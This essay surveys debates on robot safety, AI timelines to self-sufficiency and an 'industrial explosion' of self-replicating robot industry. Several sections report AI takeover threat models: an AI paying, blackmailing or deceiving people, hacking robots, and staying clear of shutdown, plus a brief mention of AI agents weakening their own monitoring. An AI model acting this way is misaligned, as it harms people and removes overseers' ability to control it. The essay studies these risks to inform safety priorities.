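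These two arguments limit each other. Robots would hardly need a separate field if most methods carried over easily, but newcomers would struggle to make quick progress if none did. The institute's case therefore holds only if some methods, but not most, carry over easily. That is plausible, but the evidence so far is a handful of studies.

The institute concedes that it is still easier for AI systems to act through people than through robots, but it expects that to change if robots in use generate enough data to solve manipulation. A footnote adds that dexterous robots could arrive before AI systems can advance robotics research by themselves. If AI systems could do that research first, a safe digital AI might work out how to make robots safe, and people would have less reason to start working on robot safety now.

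Anyone can check the Physical AI Safety Institute's figures for company funding. Its claim that few people work on safety deserves more caution, because it depends on whose work the institute counts as safety work and because the institute asks the public for donations.

### Can safety research start too early?

If useful general-purpose robots are decades away, much of today's safety research may be out of date before anyone needs it. Understanding AI forecasts a long wait and predicts that companies will eventually make legged robots safe at scale. It describes this as difficult engineering that advances in AI won't necessarily speed up.

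Safety researchers also risk studying the wrong kind of machine. Isola notes that researchers are still pursuing different designs for robot brains, including world models and systems that keep learning. Assumptions can also become outdated quickly. The institute's own paper says that developers don't use language models to control robots directly because the models perform poorly, but within months GPT-6 Astra was outperforming specialised robot models on several tests.

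A related objection is that very capable language models will simply "solve" robotics. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson (2026), who are launching a research laboratory called Convergent Robotics, argue that robotics has no single solution because physical work requires many different abilities, which robots will acquire gradually while already in use. They also point out that current models need a lot of robot-specific training. In the training mixture for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, 97.6% of the examples came from sources such as other robots, labelled images and descriptions of subtasks.

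They say they would see less need for separate methods of aligning robot models if strong physical skills could emerge from text alone. Astra's results are evidence in that direction, but they don't quite meet that condition because the model also works with images and still struggles with dexterity.

Astra therefore weakens the case for early work in one respect, because language-model safety research will be more relevant to robots than the institute expected if general models end up controlling them. It strengthens the case in another, because capable robots may arrive sooner if software could improve machines that already exist. The safest investments are those that do not depend on the model's design, such as realistic test rooms, records of accidents and better definitions of safe behaviour. Alt and colleagues say that even if they were wrong about the models, it would remain important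 to monitor robots and specify what the robots should do.

### Will unsafe robots fail to sell?

The institute accepts much of this objection. Published robot models typically succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts on controlled tests, and few households would buy a machine that failed so often. Makers will have to fix ordinary failures, such as freezing or breaking a plate, to have a product. The institute wants researchers to focus on robots that perform very well in tests but cause unexpected harm in use.

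The market is better at correcting failures that the buyer notices and pays for than failures that hurt someone else. Alt and colleagues cite British factories in the 1830s, where machines cost many workers their fingers and hands before regulation addressed the danger. The machines still sold because the owners profited from them. Perlo and colleagues cite several recent reports of industrial injuries rising after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. A spectator at a robot show is in a similar position to those factory workers, since he didn't choose the machine and can't return it.

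Rare failures also make it hard for buyers to judge a robot's safety, because almost no owner of a widely sold robot would ever see one. Software updates make this harder, because the robot may behave differently a month after purchase.

Making a robot safer can also make it less useful. Alt and colleagues cite IS-Bench, a test on which models that had to reason about safety first behaved more safely but were substantially less capable. A company competing on how many chores its robot can finish would have a reason to leave that reasoning out. The institute hopes that research can reduce this loss of capability. Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and clearer liability, which would make manufacturers legally responsible for some injuries to bystanders.

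The sceptics are probably right that companies will work to prevent ordinary breakages without encouragement. Their argument is much less convincing for rare injuries, harm to people who are not customers, and deliberate misuse.

### What does existing safety engineering cover?

The research organisation RAND takes a moderate view. It expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and thinks companies could reduce the risks by properly applying existing good practice for machines that combine software with physical parts. But it also warns that a single software update might give a hostile AI control of millions of robots. These positions are compatible because well-understood safeguards, such as requiring a valid digital signature on every update, only work if manufacturers include them.

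Alt and colleagues argue that existing standards mostly treat safety as a mechanical problem of preventing forceful collisions. That approach suits driverless cars, which should avoid touching anything but the road, but robots must handle objects to do tasks such as washing plates. A robot can also endanger someone without exceeding any force limit, for example by gently handing a knife to a toddler.

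They go too far when they say that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact. European machinery law already requires makers to assess a machine's risks more generally. But requiring an assessment doesn't give makers a method for it, and researchers can't ethically stage many of the accidents they want robots to avoid.

The answer therefore depends on the harm. For falls, crushing and overheated batteries, engineers have the right kinds of tools but still need to finish adapting them to humanoids. Someone worried mainly about injuries in the next two years would do better to fund collision tests and standards committees than research into the inner workings of VLAs. The older tools only partly address the risks from open-ended instructions and misaligned plans.

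### Should work on digital AI come first?

There is a strong case for prioritizing digital AI safety over robot safety, because AI agents have already broken into computer systems and weakened their own monitoring. They are also much easier to test than robots. If the same models later control robots, making the models trustworthy would help in both settings.

The institute replies by judging robot safety as many charitable funders would, on whether it is important, neglected and tractable. When few people work on a problem, the first researchers may find valuable work that is still fairly easy. Those researchers would not necessarily have to leave digital safety. The institute says that many young roboticists care about safety but end up making robots more capable because no programme exists to help them work on safety instead.

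Neglect alone doesn't show that a problem is urgent, since others may have correctly judged it premature. The funding comparison also leaves out a downside, since tools that reveal why a robot fails can help its maker build a more capable one. Alt and colleagues accept this but say that careful choices about what to study and publish can speed up safety more than capability. They give no example of where they would draw the line, so for now they have stated an intention more than answered the objection.

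The number of people involved matters too. Training a few dozen roboticists in safety is easy to justify even if capable robots are 20 years away, but moving hundreds of language-model researchers into robotics would require much more confidence that those robots are coming soon.

### Does an AI catastrophe require robots?

Researchers disagree about priorities partly because they disagree about how an AI system could cause harm on a very large scale. In January 2026, Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI. It means a population of AI systems, with all the machinery that supports them, that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died.

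If everyone died, today's AI systems would not last long, because they need electricity and power stations need repairs. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and house the chips in new buildings. Cotra concludes that an AI system would have to become self-sufficient before it killed everyone, or it would destroy itself too.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI that can't replace people is vulnerable because it needs constant power and runs in a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or switch off. If it began to build a robot industry, others might notice and attack before it was finished. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* concludes that progress in robotics helps show how close AI systems are to being able to take over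 and stay in control.

RAND researchers studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, a pandemic or deliberate heating of the planet. According to The Sociable, they too concluded that an AI would need to be able to operate without human maintainers, and that it would also need the aim of causing extinction, access to important physical systems, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed more tangible dangers to him than "AI doom".

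The opposing view is that lacking a body would not limit an AI much, because it could use people. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that crime bosses have run their organisations from prison. An AI could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask for their help. It could also do anything a remote worker or hacker can do. The supplement cites language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another whose output led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

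These examples show that text from a model can get people to travel from one place to another. They are much weaker evidence that people would carry out a long and visibly harmful plan. The man in the alleged Miami airport plot, for example, gave up. Dividing a plan into steps that each look harmless might avoid this problem. The supplement suggests that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. That claim depends mainly on how much such an AI could work out without experiments, which robot demonstrations can't show.

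Yudkowsky and Soares say in their supplement that an AI could take over existing robots by hacking them or manipulating their owners, and that companies might hand over the controls voluntarily. They add that the longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots there will be for it to use. Slow progress in AI could therefore make robots a larger part of the danger.

Much of the dispute disappears once the possible outcomes are separated.

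| Outcome | Would the AI need robots? |
|---|---|
| Very large numbers of deaths | No, if people or hacked equipment carried out the physical steps |
| Lasting control over people | Probably not, if people kept doing the physical work |
| Survival and growth after human extinction | Yes, or some other machinery that needs no people |

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical jobs, so she advises against waiting until AI is self-sufficient to put safeguards in place. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* also accepts that an AI could rule by enslaving people, or kill everyone along with itself, without any robots. The need to survive limits only an AI that plans ahead and cares about its future. It might not stop an AI that made a catastrophic mistake or followed the orders of someone who wanted mass death.

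The limit could also weaken over time. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies to Vermeer that once people had lost control, an AI would not need to hurry and could depend on human labour for decades while it built replacements. This reply assumes that people would not regain control during those decades, even though they would still be running the power stations. That assumption is part of what the two sides dispute.

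### How long until machines could do without people?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036. Timothy B. Lee, who runs Understanding AI, gives a median estimate of 50 years, with a less than 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never does. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee explain why their estimates are so far apart.

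Cotra believes that the main thing holding robots back is the AI that controls them. If AI became good enough to control existing bodies, the limit would be how many bodies factories could make. Lee thinks the bodies are a separate obstacle. A human body can work for decades and heals after a cut, while a robot with an elbow motor that wears out in a week is not worth buying. He expects that going from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots would take another 10 to 20 years. His example is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that already worked well when he saw it six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

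Lee also points to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experts have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of specialists know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on this work, because automating it would be profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

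Lee and Cotra agree on an intermediate stage in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before AI becomes fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people would refuse. He thinks this arrangement would need tens of millions of people, because small manual jobs are scattered around the world. For example, a mine in Chile might need someone on site for the 1% of the work that its robots can't do. Cotra thinks thousands of people might be enough.

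This stage matters for safety because it would let AI systems get skilled manual work done through people, without any progress in robot manipulation. But those people could still stop working, and full automation would remove that check on AI.

### When robots can build robots

Robots would have the largest effects if they could make and maintain more robots, along with the mines, power stations and chip factories that robots depend on. Industry today grows slowly partly because new factories need workers, who can't be manufactured. If robots did the work, each factory's output could be used to build more factories and more robots.

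*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes how this might happen. AI would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robot factories would then replace the workers, and very small machines might eventually replace the factories.

To estimate how fast robots could multiply, they compare the value of factory equipment with what it produces. US manufacturing generates about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of physical capital, so factories would take roughly two years to produce new equipment worth as much as what they already have. They think good management by AI could make this two to four times as fast. After allowing for factors that would slow growth, they estimate that the number of robots would initially double in about a year or less. The estimate starts from the point when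 AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, which it cannot do today.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses more detailed data from US government tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The steel industry needs electricity and machinery, for example, and the machinery industry needs steel. Binder adds the cost of robots and computers to replace the workers, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. One of the main estimates in the technical version, *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, is a continuous growth rate of 0.788 a year, which gives a doubling time of about ten and a half months (ln 2/0.788 years).

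A $30,000 robot that does work worth $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The economy would take much longer to double because it would also have to double its power stations, steelworks and buildings. Binder estimates that doubling would take 20 months if people consumed half the output. A later instalment, *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, allows for better production methods and estimates doubling times of four to eight months.

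Binder disagrees with Lee about hardware. People who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Binder infers that simple grippers would be enough for a capable AI, especially if engineers redesigned tools and factories for machines. The example is good evidence that skill can make up for a crude hand, but it doesn't address Lee's main complaint, which is about how long robot hands last.

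A robot industry could be dangerous even if its AI obeyed every order. Binder points out that citizens have some influence over governments because governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers. A government that owned an automated economy and army could ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich governments already can. Alt and colleagues add that a coup now needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, but might one day need only a few people at the top. If an economy doubled every year, a rival that fell two years behind would have a quarter of the leader's output.

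### From 100,000 robots to a billion

Suppose the world had 100,000 capable robots. Reaching a billion would take a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13 doublings.

| Time for each doubling | Time to reach one billion |
|---|---|
| Six months | Under 7 years |
| One year | About 13 years |
| Two years | About 27 years |
| Six years | About 80 years |

The last row uses the most recent doubling time for the world's stock of robots of all kinds, according to Davidson and Hadshar. They expect growth to speed up as production becomes cheaper. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, which is near the middle of their range, the robots would reach a billion in less than six years.

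Starting from a small number makes early growth easier. Ordinary factories with human workers can switch from other products to make the first few million robots, much as they already make cars. Several early doublings would therefore not show that robots could sustain themselves. A billion robots working around the clock would work about as many hours as 4.2 billion people on a 40-hour week, roughly the whole human workforce. Robots would have to do most of the work of making robots only towards the end of the 13 doublings.

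The number of robots factories must build depends considerably on how long robots last, because doubling the number in use every year also means replacing those that wear out. If robots lasted five years on average and failed at random, factories would have to build about 29% more than if robots lasted forever. If they lasted one year on average, factories would have to build almost two and a half times as many.

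At one doubling a year, the final doubling would also require factories to make about 500 million robots in a single year, more than five times the number of motor vehicles the world now produces annually. In the technical version, Binder assumes that each robot uses about one kilowatt, so a billion of them running continuously would need more than a quarter of the electricity the world generates today. If each robot needed as much computing as one common estimate for a human brain, a billion would also need about 33 million servers with eight advanced chips each. The brain estimate is uncertain by a factor of thousands, so computing could be a minor constraint or the main obstacle.

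### What could stop the growth?

Binder and Lee between them raise most of the likely limits.

| Limit | How it could slow growth | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Generation might take four years to double at first | The next doubling might take two |
| Chips | Advanced chip factories are complex and slow to build | Companies could start more of them early |
| Machine tools | There are too few to equip many new robot factories | Factories could make more tools first |
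| Oil | A fourfold larger economy could use up most reserves | Solar and nuclear power, with doubling times nearer two years |
| Metals | Poorer ores could need two to three times as much equipment | Mining is only about 1% of output |
| Construction | Most factories take one to two years to build | Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days |
| Unwritten expertise | AI may not know how to run or repair every machine | Training on the job, or trial and error |
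| Regulation | Governments could restrict automated industry | None needed in countries that allow it |

Electricity and chips look like the most serious material limits. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. One reader of the first part argued that advanced chips would be a tighter bottleneck, perhaps after the first few doublings. Binder doubted this because chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he had not studied the question in detail. Even with a small share, chips could still limit production if nothing can replace them.

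Raw materials and energy would not set a fixed limit anywhere near a billion robots. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots that used as little energy as a human body. This is a physical limit, though, and gives little indication of how fast anyone could build the solar panels.

Another of Binder's readers asked who would buy so much, arguing that if people stayed in control, growth should stop once they had what they wanted. Others replied that countries in an arms race might never have enough. Binder thinks competition would also defeat most attempts at regulation, because any country that allowed automated industry would become much richer than those that didn't. That worry is reasonable, but governments have options besides accepting the robots or watching their neighbours do so. A country that controls the supply of advanced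 chips, for instance, has some power over what happens elsewhere.

The most important limit for safety may be the last few tasks that machines can't do. Binder argues that these tasks would hardly slow growth. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before there were no more workers to move. But people could still bring the economy to a halt if they did 5% of the work. Growth could therefore become explosive well before AI became self-sufficient.

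### Which disagreements are about dates, harm or priorities?

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about when self-sufficient AI will arrive. They share a picture of what it would be, but their dates are about 40 years apart. Evidence about hardware could bring them closer. Cotra says she would want to know why robots lack good hands, and Lee's doubts would weaken if robots worked for years with cheap repairs. The institute's bet is also about timing, but it depends only on whether robots become dexterous before AI can do robotics research.

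Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with RAND about what an AI would need to cause harm. They could accept Lee's date and be no less worried, because their main scenarios need only people, computers and perhaps a laboratory. Someone who thinks an AI is dangerous only once it can do without human workers would find the same date a considerable relief. Better robot demonstrations wouldn't resolve this dispute. Evidence that AI systems can get people to carry out long, harmful plans, or that they repeatedly fail to, would be more relevant.

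The argument over digital AI is about priorities, so people can agree on everything else and still disagree about it. Two funders might both expect dexterous robots in 2036 and consider them dangerous. One might fund robot safety research now because a research field takes a decade to build. The other might spend the same money on software agent safety because it believes that if software agents go wrong first, nobody will get the chance to make robots safe.
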